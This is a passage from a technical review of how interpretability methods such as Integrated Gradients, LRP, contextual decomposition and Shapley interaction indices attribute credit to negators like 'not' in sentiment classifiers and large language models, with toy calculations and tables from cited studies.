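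The cross term is negative for every threshold, so it has the right sign even where IG gives "not" very little attribution. But its size varies between models that give the same outputs on all real sentences, while the second difference does not.

Networks built from ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, when they compute the explanation. The network needs no retraining, and the smoother version requires fewer points on the path.

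According to Jumelet and Zuidema, Archipelago clusters words whose effects don't simply add up and scores each cluster as the output with only those words present minus the baseline output. For "not good" this gives −1, which includes the words' individual effects as well as their joint effect. Group ablation, which removes both words and records the change, also gives −1. Integrated Directional Gradients, an extension of IG, also scores groups, but Jumelet and Zuidema didn't test it. The correct score for the same pair can be −2, −1 or −0.5 depending on the method, so comparing scores from different methods means little.

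### Negation in an LSTM

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) reports the most direct experiment on negation. It used an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates an internal state. Components called gates multiply parts of the state to control what the network keeps and what it adds. Through these multiplications, an earlier "not" can change the effect of a later "good".

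Their method, contextual decomposition, takes a phrase and splits the state at every step into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ includes everything that involves other words. To keep the parts separate through a curved function such as tanh, the method gives each ingredient its average contribution over all orders of adding the ingredients, much like a Shapley value. With two ingredients, $y_1$ gets

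$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\right]$$

The gates then multiply these sums together. Products of terms from the phrase alone go into $\beta$, and products that mix the phrase with other words go into $\gamma$. At the end of the sentence, the classifier's weights turn $\beta$ into a score for the phrase.

For the negation experiment, Murdoch and colleagues searched SST, a set of film-review sentences in which people labeled the sentiment of every phrase. They looked for phrases of fewer than ten words that combined a negator, such as "not" or "lacks", with a phrase that had a sentiment of its own. They calculated the interaction between the two by subtracting both of their scores from the score of the whole phrase.

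Negations that turned criticism into praise, such as "isn't a bad film", had clearly different interactions from those that turned praise into criticism, such as "isn't very interesting". Both kinds were near the edges of the distribution for all short phrases. This is good evidence that the LSTM had learned to reverse sentiment, because a network that treated every negator as a sign of criticism would not produce interactions in both directions.

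Murdoch and colleagues could not run the same test on IG. They scored a phrase under IG by adding up its words' scores, so subtracting the parts always leaves zero. The only competitor was leave-one-out, a form of occlusion, whose interactions for the two kinds of negation overlapped noticeably around zero. (For the toy "not good", leave-one-out scores give −1 − (−1) − (−2) = +2, the second difference with its sign reversed, so anyone repeating the test should check the direction of the scores.)

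They did compare IG on other tasks. One measured how well word scores matched the coefficients of a simple linear classifier. Another measured how well the scores separated positive from negative phrases, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1, using long phrases whose sentiment opposed that of the whole review.

| Method | Correlation with linear coefficients | Separation of opposing phrases |
|---|---|---|
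| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.38 | 0.61 |

IG gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases. Murdoch and colleagues consider this a failure because they expect a positive phrase to have a positive score. But a faithful IG score can be negative for a positive word, as it was for "good", which scored −0.8 with the switch at 0.1. The task favors methods that report what a phrase would contribute alone, which is the aim of contextual decomposition. It is a fair test for someone who wants to see how a model combines praise and criticism, but it is weaker evidence that IG misdescribes the model.

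The comparison also depended on how IG was set up. Murdoch and colleagues used a row of periods as the baseline and rescaled the scores of each review. They chose this setup after extended experimentation and advice from IG's creators. On a second dataset of Yelp reviews, numerical problems made about 6% of the IG results unusable.

### "Not bad" in two other networks

Janizek and colleagues used Integrated Hessians to compare two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. In the convolutional network, most of the interactions were negative, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad".

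The pair scores help to locate the fault, which lies in the model and not in the attribution method. The convolutional network failed to treat "not bad" as a unit. However, this is only one example sentence, and the wrong label had already shown that there was a problem.

A model can show a positive interaction in "not bad" without reversing "bad". Janizek and colleagues found that several negative adjectives describing the same noun also interact positively with each other, because each additional complaint has less effect. A model could treat "not" as one more complaint. Suppose "not" and "bad" each lower the log-odds of "positive" by 2, starting from a probability of 0.50. One of them lowers the probability to 0.12 and both lower it to 0.02, so the second difference is 0.02 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.50 = +0.28. The interaction is positive even though the classifier has confidently mistaken "not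 bad" for a negative phrase.

Testing "not good" as well shows that this model does not really reverse meaning. If "good" raises the log-odds by 2, the interaction calculated from probabilities is 0.50 − 0.88 − 0.12 + 0.50 = 0, whereas a real reversal would give a negative number. Using the log-odds as the target also shows this, since the interaction is then zero for both phrases.

Dhamdhere and colleagues looked for interactions in a convolutional sentiment classifier, using 100 test sentences. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation accounted for 0.778 of the total change in output. They expect negation to appear as an interaction between the negator and the sentiment word, and they write that a network with no detectable interaction "needs fixing". That standard is reasonable, provided the method would detect such an interaction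 if the network had one.

Their shortcut makes this less certain. Like exact Shapley values, the exact index is impractical to compute for long texts, so they first used IG to select a few influential words and then looked for interactions only among those. In the toy model, IG gives "good" a score of zero in "not good", so a filter based on IG could discard "good" and the search would then miss the interaction. Adding the words in each negator's scope to the selected set by hand would avoid this.

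### Tests with known rules

No one knows for certain which interactions a model trained on film reviews has learned. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore trained small LSTMs on two artificial languages until the models classified every string correctly, which requires learning each language's rule. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols match. As with "not" and "good" in "not good", neither symbol decides the answer alone. In the other language, a valid string consists of correctly nested round and square brackets.

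They then checked where each method ranked the interactions that the rule requires. A score of 1 means the method always ranked them at the top, and random rankings score about 0.5.

| Method | Matching symbols: zero baseline | Matching symbols: valid strings | Matching symbols: invalid strings | Brackets: zero baseline | Brackets: swapped types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
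| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

The columns for valid and invalid strings each average over many baselines of that kind. The swapped baseline replaces each round bracket with a square one and vice versa, which preserves the string's structure.

The zero baseline never gave a perfect result, although every model had mastered its rule. A researcher using this baseline could easily have blamed the model for a missing interaction. Archipelago and Integrated Hessians were each perfect on the matching symbols with one of the baselines, so the results are more mixed than Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail to find the right interactions. The Shapley-Taylor index did best overall.

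These results may not carry over to negation in English. Jumelet and Zuidema tested a RoBERTa model that judges whether sentences are grammatical, this time scoring how highly each word's interaction with its grammatical parent ranked. The zero baseline was among the better choices, with scores of 0.74 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.58 for Integrated Hessians. In "The film is not good", a parser would probably attach "not" to "is", so a strong interaction between "not" and "good" would count as a mistake.

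### A negation circuit in a model's weights

All these methods infer interactions from a model's outputs or slopes. In some networks it is possible to read them from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input and leave out the usual curved function. Every output of such a layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs:

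$$\text{output} = x^\top Q\, x = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\, x_i x_j$$

The matrix $Q$ therefore lists every interaction exactly, with no baseline or path.

Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer language model of this type on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. To label each layer's inputs and outputs, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into features with more recognizable meanings. In layer 4 they found an output feature that is active on negators such as "not", "never" and "wasn't" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. An almost exactly opposite feature makes words such as "bad" and "sad" more likely.

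The weights behind the first feature resemble an AND gate. Input features for negative sentiment interact strongly with input features for negators, but neither kind has much effect alone. If the story so far suggests a negative word is coming and the current word is "not", the layer raises the chance of a positive word instead.

Two directions in the input account for most of this behavior, with weights of 0.62 and −0.66. Suppose for simplicity that the weights are exactly opposite, $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$, and that the directions are the sum and the difference of a sentiment signal $s$ and a negation signal $n$:

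$$\lambda\,\frac{(s + n)^2}{2} - \lambda\,\frac{(s - n)^2}{2} = 2\lambda\, s n$$

The two terms cancel if either signal is zero, and otherwise leave the product of the two signals, the same kind of term that reverses sentiment in the toy model. Using only the two directions, Pearce and colleagues predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 for large activations.

This shows that a trained language model can handle negation by multiplying two signals. With a zero baseline, IG would split the credit for a plain product equally between the two signals, so it would not miss the negator at this step, though the rest of the network could still change the score. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit, so it isn't evidence that most models, or most negations, work this way. The circuit also predicts the word after "not", which is a different task from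 judging a finished phrase such as "not good".

### Interactions in longer texts

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the length of the text and the number of words in each group. A 25-word sentence has 300 pairs of words, and a 512-word review has 130,816. A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs but about 75 million groups of five.

Integrated Hessians scales better to many inputs than methods that run the model separately for each pair. Janizek and colleagues estimated that an approximate Shapley-based method would take 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 examples with 500 inputs each, even for a small network. But in language models, every word has hundreds or thousands of embedding dimensions, and the number of second derivatives grows with the square of the total number of dimensions across all words. Jumelet and Zuidema could not compute the full set for RoBERTa.

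Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid checking every group by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Their method runs the model on carefully chosen masked copies of a text, then finds a small set of interactions that reproduces the outputs. It represents the output as a Fourier sum over groups of words $T$, where $S$ is the set of words left unmasked:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

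Each coefficient $F(T)$ measures the effect of one group of words. Kang and colleagues report that SPEX works with about 1,000 input features, while earlier interaction methods handle only about 20. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced model outputs up to 20% more faithfully than single-word methods.

Kang and colleagues' running example is a double negative, "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies "never fails" as an interaction. The positive scores may be faithful, although Kang and colleagues present them as a mistake. Masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative, so "never" supports the positive prediction, and masking "fails" might well have the same effect. In the earlier double-negation example, each "not" also had a positive Shapley value. SPEX explains the positive scores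 for "never" and "fails" by showing that the two words work together.

SPEX is meant for large language models, but its sentiment experiments used DistilBERT. The larger model in its main experiments, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, answered questions about Wikipedia articles and other passages. The example therefore doesn't show how a large language model handles negation.

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a text with 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracting the interactions from the trees. The reduction relies on a pattern they found in 20 film reviews and 20 image captions. When a group of words had a large coefficient, so did more than 80% of the groups made by dropping one of its words.

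Double negation may not follow that pattern. For the toy model with two negators, only two Fourier coefficients are nonzero: 0.5 for the pair of negators and −0.5 for all three words. Removing one word from either group leaves a group with a coefficient of zero in all but one case, so this function would score about 17% on Butler and colleagues' measure. Real models are unlikely to be this simple, but a phrase like "never fails" could be harder for ProxySPEX than its average results suggest.

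The results are also hard to read. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to describe a model's behavior on one review without losing accuracy, and someone checking a single "not" would have to search through them. The signs can also be confusing, because a positive coefficient for a single word means that its presence lowers the output. Formulas can convert the coefficients into Shapley values and other familiar scores.

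It is also hard to check such explanations against human judgment. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that in one of the SPEX tests, people had marked a flat set of supporting facts, while SPEX returns combinations. It also notes that researchers have tried SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

Someone who already suspects that a particular "not" and "good" interact doesn't need to search for interactions. Computing the second difference for the pair takes four runs of the model: with both words, with each one alone and with neither. The main difficulty is removing "good", because deleting it leaves the fragment "The film is not". Replacing it with a neutral adjective such as "long" keeps the sentence natural. Repeating the four runs with "bad" instead of "good" shows whether the interaction changes sign, as it should if the model reverses sentiment.

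## Evidence from sentiment classifiers

Researchers have rarely run four-way comparisons of this kind on trained sentiment classifiers. Most published measurements of how attribution methods treat negated sentences date from 2015 to 2022 and cover LSTMs, convolutional networks and the BERT family, so they don't describe current models. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) reports the most detailed measurements. It compares the plain gradient, Gradient × Input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and four versions of LRP, but leaves out Integrated Gradients (IG).

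### Subtraction as a test with known answers

Arras and colleagues began with arithmetic tasks, for which the correct scores are known. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit each on sequences of random numbers. Only two numbers in each sequence mattered, and these occupied a separate slot of the input so that the network could recognize them. In one task the network had to add the two numbers, and in the other it had to subtract the second from the first, which requires keeping track of their order.

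A perfect method would give each relevant number a score that tracks its value, and give every other number a score of zero. Gradient × Input, occlusion, contextual decomposition and the best version of LRP all did this almost exactly on addition. The table shows averages over 50 networks for subtraction, where the ideal correlations are 100% and −100%.

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of score on the two numbers |
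|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| LRP, signal takes all | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal split | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |

Versions of LRP differ in how they divide relevance between an LSTM's gate and the signal it multiplies. The "signal takes all" rule gives the gate none, while the equal split gives it half.

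Occlusion recovered the first number but not the second, and it put three quarters of its total score on irrelevant numbers. Arras and colleagues think that a missing number confused the networks, because every training sequence had contained two. The usual objection to occlusion is that it creates inputs unlike the training data. Deleting "not" mostly avoids this problem, but replacing its embedding with zeros, as they did with the numbers, leaves a gap that the model may never have seen.

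The success of Gradient × Input on the arithmetic test is less impressive than it looks, because subtraction is linear and the slope times the input is exactly right for linear functions. Unlike the two numbers in a subtraction, "not" and "good" interact, and in the toy model of "not good" the Gradient × Input scores did not add up to the output. Arras and colleagues describe passing the arithmetic test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method, which seems right.

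With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients (IG) would match Gradient × Input on a perfectly linear function. Its performance on these networks is hard to predict because the relevant numbers in the subtraction task were always between 0.5 and 1, and at least half of IG's path would pass through values below that range.

### Deleting words from film reviews

The second experiment used a real sentiment classifier, a bidirectional LSTM from Li and colleagues. It reads each sentence in both directions and chooses among five classes, from very negative to very positive. It chose the correct class for 46.3% of full sentences.

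Arras and colleagues took 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words and deleted up to three words from each. For correctly classified sentences, they deleted the highest-scored words first, which should lower accuracy. For misclassified sentences, they deleted the lowest-scored words first, which should raise accuracy by removing the words that misled the model. They scaled the results so that random deletion is 0 and occlusion, measured by the change in probability, is 100.

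| Method | Highest scores first | Lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |
| Occlusion, change in class score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, change in probability | 100 | 100 |

The scale favors occlusion because the test removes words much as occlusion does. LRP still came within three points of occlusion in the first column, using one forward and one backward pass, but only with one rule for the gates. With the equal split, LRP did no better than deleting words at random, so a report that LRP did well or badly on an LSTM means little unless it specifies the rule.

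The second column is probably more relevant to negators, which often work against the other words in a sentence. The plain gradient did worse than chance there because its scores have no sign, so low scores go to words that don't matter, such as "the", instead of words that support the wrong class.

Neither column isolates negators, though. Gradient × Input could have scored 66 while ranking every "not" perfectly, or while missing every one.

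### Average scores for negated praise

For evidence on negators themselves, Arras and colleagues built short phrases out of words that the classifier demonstrably understood:

1. They collected the 50 words that the classifier rated positive most strongly.
2. From a list of 39 negators, they kept the eight that the classifier rated neutral on their own.
3. They paired every negator with every positive word. The classifier called 60% of the pairs negative, 26% neutral and 14% positive.
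4. They dropped negators that made fewer than 40% of their pairs negative.
5. They averaged the LRP scores over the remaining pairs that the classifier called negative.

The five negators that remained were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor". "Not" is missing, although the published table labels the whole group "not". Combining these five with the 50 positive words gives 250 pairs, of which 213 came out negative. Arras and colleagues built phrases with intensifiers in a similar way. All scores are for the class the model predicted.

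| Phrase type | Negator | Intensifier | Sentiment word | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 2.5 | – | −1.4 | 213 |
| "very good" | – | 1.1 | 4.5 | 347 |
| "very bad" | – | 0.8 | 4.3 | 173 |
| "not very good" | 2.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | 1,745 |

In phrases with a negator, the negator gets the largest score, and the positive words count against the negative classification. An intensifier supports the classification but contributes much less than the word it intensifies. A reader would expect this pattern, and it shows that an attribution method can give negators substantial weight in a trained classifier.

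This result is weaker evidence than it seems, for several reasons. The first is that LRP scores add up to the score of the predicted class, apart from a share that the network's constants absorb. For "not good" they add up to 1.1, so if "good" has a negative score, "not" must have a larger positive one. Arras and colleagues kept only the pairs that the model read as negative, so the ranking was close to guaranteed.

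The scores also don't show that the model reverses meaning. Arras and colleagues tried the same procedure on negated criticism such as "not bad", and the classifier labelled 81% of those pairs negative, 18% very negative and 1% neutral. They left these phrases out of the table because the classifier almost never accounted for the negation. This was a reasonable way to keep the model's errors out of a study of explanations, but it also removed the comparison between "not good" and "not bad" needed to tell whether a negator reverses sentiment. In this classifier, a word like "never" could turn praise into criticism but not the other way round.

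The third reason is that the LRP rule could underrate a negator that works mainly through gates. A word can influence an LSTM both by setting gates and by adding content to the network's memory, but this rule gives all the credit to the added content. In the toy model, "not" acted purely as a gate, so it scored 0. Here the negators scored 2.5, which must reflect only the content they added.

### Two low scores with different causes

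Arras and colleagues then examined individual mistakes. The classifier labeled "it never fails to engage us" as negative, and LRP assigned little relevance to "never" and a lot to "fails".

To find out whether the method or the model was at fault, Arras and colleagues tested shorter versions of the sentence. The classifier called "engages us" positive and "never engages us" negative, and LRP marked "never" as relevant in the second phrase. So the method could detect the word, and the classifier could use it. The classifier also called "fails to engage us" negative, and it gave the full sentence the same label despite the added "never". Arras and colleagues conclude that the classifier ignored "never" in the full sentence, and suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed it.

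That conclusion is convincing, although comparing exact class scores would have been better than comparing labels, since "never" may have made the prediction less negative without changing the label. The same classifier also labeled "never a must-see film" very positive but accounted for the negation in "neither a must-see film", so what it had learned about one negator evidently didn't carry over to another.

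Li and colleagues had found the opposite case four years earlier, with the plain gradient. They tested a simple recurrent network on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Almost all the saliency fell on the second clause, yet the network classified the sentence as very negative. When given only "though the plot is interesting", it predicted "positive" with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have determined the negative classification, so the gradient was wrong to score it so low. Li and colleagues suggest that gradients are too rough an approximation for such a nonlinear function.

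"Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP" examines negation and gradient scores separately. Its evidence on negation comes from plots of the network's internal representations, in which "not" reverses the values of some dimensions. Its saliency maps for sentiment all use sentences built on "I hate the movie". None of these sentences contains a negator, so the maps don't show how gradient scores treat negation.

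### Why the study left out Integrated Gradients

Arras and colleagues computed all of their scores for negators with LRP. They excluded IG because it had done worse than contextual decomposition in one earlier study and worse than LRP in another.

The first, by Murdoch and colleagues, included a test against a linear classifier's coefficients. Arras and colleagues consider this test inadequate because a linear classifier ignores context, and they warn that matching scores to human-labeled phrases could mislead for the same reason. It is therefore odd that they exclude a method for performing worse on such tests.

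The second was by Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They shuffled sentences from different Yelp reviews, joined them ten at a time and had a classifier label the result. A method got a hit if the word it scored highest came from a review whose label matched the classifier's. The table gives the share of hits. Choosing words at random gives 0.66 to 0.70.

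| Network | IG on the logit | IG on the probability | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| GRU | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Quasi-LSTM | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Quasi-GRU | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

A GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM, and the "quasi" networks combine gates with convolution. On sentiment, IG did better than LRP on three of the five networks, but LRP did better on the LSTM, the kind of network that Arras and colleagues studied. LRP's lead was larger when Poerner and colleagues used an LSTM to sort newsgroup posts by topic. They computed IG with 50 steps and suspected that the LSTM needed more.

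So there was some reason to expect IG to do worse on an LSTM, but not enough to assume it would score negators wrongly. The spliced reviews can't test whether it does, because "not" and "good" normally sit in the same sentence, and ranking either one first counts as a hit.

### Negation filters inside a convolutional network

A different study did apply a form of IG to negation, but to the network's hidden units and not to its words. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit $y$ as the part of the IG scores that passes through it:

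$$\text{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Conductance uses the slopes at each point on the usual path of integrated gradients (IG). By the chain rule, the conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the same total as the IG attributions.

In the toy model $f = g - 2gn$, conductance separates two effects that cancel out in the IG score of "good". Suppose one hidden unit copies the adjective's sentiment $g$ and another computes the product $gn$. For "not good", the first unit has a conductance of +1, all from "good". The second has a conductance of −2, with −1 from each word. Adding these up by word gives the IG scores of 0 for "good" and −1 for "not".

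Dhamdhere and colleagues studied a convolutional sentiment classifier with 256 filters, each responding to three to six consecutive words. For "this is not good", they found three filters with high conductance in which most of the attribution went to "not good". To check whether these filters detected negation, they ran about 4,000 film-review sentences through the network and listed examples with high conductance. Some contained a clear negation, such as "if not memorable", but others only toned down praise, such as "mildly amusing", and a few were errors. The filters they found for "not bad" were more consistent, picking out phrases such as "never boring", "never fails" and "not too pretentious".

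"How Important Is a Neuron?" concludes that the network understands negation and has filters dedicated to it. The paper's examples support the view that the network learned something about negated phrases, especially negated criticism. But the paper doesn't report how many negated sentences the filters missed, or test whether switching off the negation filters changed the verdict on "not good". Across the network as a whole, conductance had an average correlation of 0.88 with the effect of switching filters off, measured over 100 sentences.

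Dhamdhere and colleagues also found that almost every filter moved the prediction in only one direction, either positive or negative. If that holds for the negation filters, the network has one set of detectors for negated praise and another for negated criticism, rather than a general operation for reversing sentiment. Neither finding shows how much IG attributed to "not" as opposed to "good", because they report attributions to the phrase.

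### Checks on BERT and its relatives

Later work used BERT. *Exploring a Sentiment Classifier*, a tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, a program that helps people inspect models, tests how well a BERT classifier handles negation. The classifier correctly labeled 91% of the 67 sentences containing "not" in a standard collection of film reviews, slightly above its accuracy on the whole collection.

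The tutorial's next example is "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which the classifier correctly called negative. A saliency map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" produced a strongly positive prediction, so the classifier had relied on the word and the saliency method had found it. Deleting the word is the right check, but the tutorial applies it to only one sentence and doesn't name the saliency method. The 91% also doesn't establish the tutorial's conclusion that the model handles negation correctly, because many reviews with "not" contain other clues, and a classifier that simply treated "not" as a negative sign would get plenty of them right.

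In *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, Lu and Datta (2022) tested whether a model applies "not" to the word that follows. Their method gives each word two Shapley values, one for being present and one for being in its place. They measure the second by shuffling words and observing how the output changes. If the model does apply "not" to the next word, both values should be large.

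Lu and Datta generated 3,072 sentences such as "The movie is not good" and "The movie is very bad", and tested four classifiers on them: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and StructBERT (a version of BERT trained to be sensitive to word order). All four classified at least 99% correctly. Word position mattered greatly for every model in the "not bad" example. It mattered less in the "not good" example, and hardly at all for DistilBERT and BERT. Lu and Datta think this is because "not" is somewhat negative on its own, so a model can classify "not good" correctly without using word order.

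To show that this weakness was real, the researchers added phrases that don't change the sentiment to the end of simple sentences, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie".

| Positive sentences with | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | StructBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase at the end, no comma | 85% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase at the end, after a comma | 96% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Phrase at the beginning | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

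DistilBERT and BERT apparently treated "good not" much like "not good". They performed well when a comma or some distance separated the two words, so they weren't just treating "not" as negative wherever it appeared. According to Lu and Datta, ordinary Shapley values would not have revealed the problem. The score for "not" in "The movie is not good" can therefore be large even if the model has learned only part of the rule for negation.

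Lu and Datta didn't compute IG scores for these sentences, but they tested IG on transformers trained to detect repeated symbols in sequences of eight. The correct explanation gives all the credit to the two matching symbols. Shapley values had a correlation of 0.99 with that explanation, compared with about 0.5 for IG and 0.35 for the plain gradient. The results for IG and the plain gradient varied enormously between runs. Neither matching symbol decides the answer alone, just as neither "not" nor "good" does, so these results are a reason to worry about IG on negation. The evidence is indirect, since a repeated symbol isn't a negator and the models weren't trained on English.

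### Few recent studies target negators

Very few papers from 2025 or 2026 evaluate IG on negated sentences. The most direct evidence is still an observation by Aghababaei and colleagues that "not" often gets most of the IG score in phrases like "not lazy", though their model rates agency rather than sentiment.

The heat maps published by Aghababaei and colleagues can't add to that evidence because the code used to draw them alters the IG scores. It gives every word in a negated phrase the phrase's total score, and it sets to zero any score whose sign is opposite to the overall classification. In "This person is far from being lazy!", for example, it removes the negative score of "lazy". Three psychologists later judged 178 texts after this processing, so their mostly favorable ratings are little evidence of how IG itself divides credit between a negation and the word it negates.

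Other recent studies address closely related questions, but not how attribution methods treat negation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses minimal pairs from film reviews, but it deletes a sentiment word such as "good" rather than a negator. It uses pairs because, when scores fail to predict a model's behavior on ordinary text, either the scores are wrong or the test is too crude to detect that they are right. A pair with a known effect can distinguish between these explanations, and this applies equally to negators. The paper accepts only sentences with exactly one sentiment word, because a second one would preserve the sentiment after the deletion. A study of negators would similarly need sentences with exactly one "not".

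*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) plots IG scores so that readers can inspect the words that carry sentiment. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* (2026), a gradient-based method applied to a large language model classifier selects "never boring" and "very little positive" among the top tenth of tokens in two reviews. These examples were chosen for illustration, and neither comes with an average score for negators.

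The deletion test, in which gradient methods trailed LRP, and the spliced reviews, in which IG sometimes beat it, thus rank attribution methods on words in general, not on negators specifically. The numbers for negators come from LRP and Shapley values, and they are more informative about the classifiers than about the attribution methods. Several of those classifiers were better at handling "not good" than at representing what it means. The evidence on IG and negation is limited to a few filters in one convolutional network and one remark about an agency model. Both suggest that IG detects negation, but nobody seems to have measured how often it does so when a minimal pair confirms that the classifier used the negator.

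## Evidence from large language models

Researchers know more about how large language models process negation than about how attribution methods score it. The models react to "not" far more reliably than they answer correctly, which makes it harder to say what a faithful score for "not" would be.

### Reacting to "not" and still answering wrongly

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each with roughly 7 billion parameters. All six were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The test used 162 questions, each in four wordings, for a total of 648 prompts. A typical prompt is "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and its affirmative partner replaces "not" with "indeed". Each pair has two one-word answers, such as "dog" for the negated prompt and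 "frog" for the affirmative one.

The measurements use the gap between the two answers' logits for a prompt $P$:

$$\Delta(P) = \text{logit}_P(\text{dog}) - \text{logit}_P(\text{frog})$$

A model is accurate on the negated prompt if the gap, the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog", is above zero. It is sensitive to the negation if the gap is larger with "not" than with "indeed". Suppose the logits of "frog" and "dog" are 6 and 2 after "indeed", and 5 and 4 after "not". The gap rises from −4 to −1, so the model is sensitive to the negation, but it is inaccurate because the gap is still below zero.

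| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

The sensitivity column shows that the models respond to "not", although the accuracy column suggests otherwise, since guessing between two answers would give an accuracy of 50%. Sensitivity counts only the direction of the change, so a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. Part of the shift may also come from "indeed", which could strengthen "frog". The choice of answer words matters less. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several correct and incorrect answers per prompt, accuracy on negated prompts was 53% to 64% and sensitivity was at least 97%.

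Commercial models also make this kind of mistake. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". It measured how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave a different answer to the negated one. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. The six open models ranged from 28.9% to 62.6%. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

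These results don't show how well the best current models handle negation, since neither commercial model was its developer's most capable. The questions are also odd enough that a person in a hurry might answer "Madrid" too, or assume that "not" was a typing error. Still, models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it, which suggests that a strong association with that answer is part of the problem.

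*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed dramatically depending on whether the same negation appeared as a prefix or as the word "not". Models also have difficulty with scope. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave two smaller models ten worked examples and asked them to mark the scope of a negator. Qwen3-4B was right 76.0% of the time when it had to copy out the words in scope, 69.8% when it had to put brackets around them and 32.6% when it had to name only the last one, so its score on any one format is a poor guide to whether it has identified the scope.

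### Shortcuts in the later layers

Zhou and colleagues blame much of the low accuracy on attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one position to another. In the later layers, some heads apparently promote words that often occur near the negated word, so "amphibian" makes "frog" more likely with or without a preceding "not".

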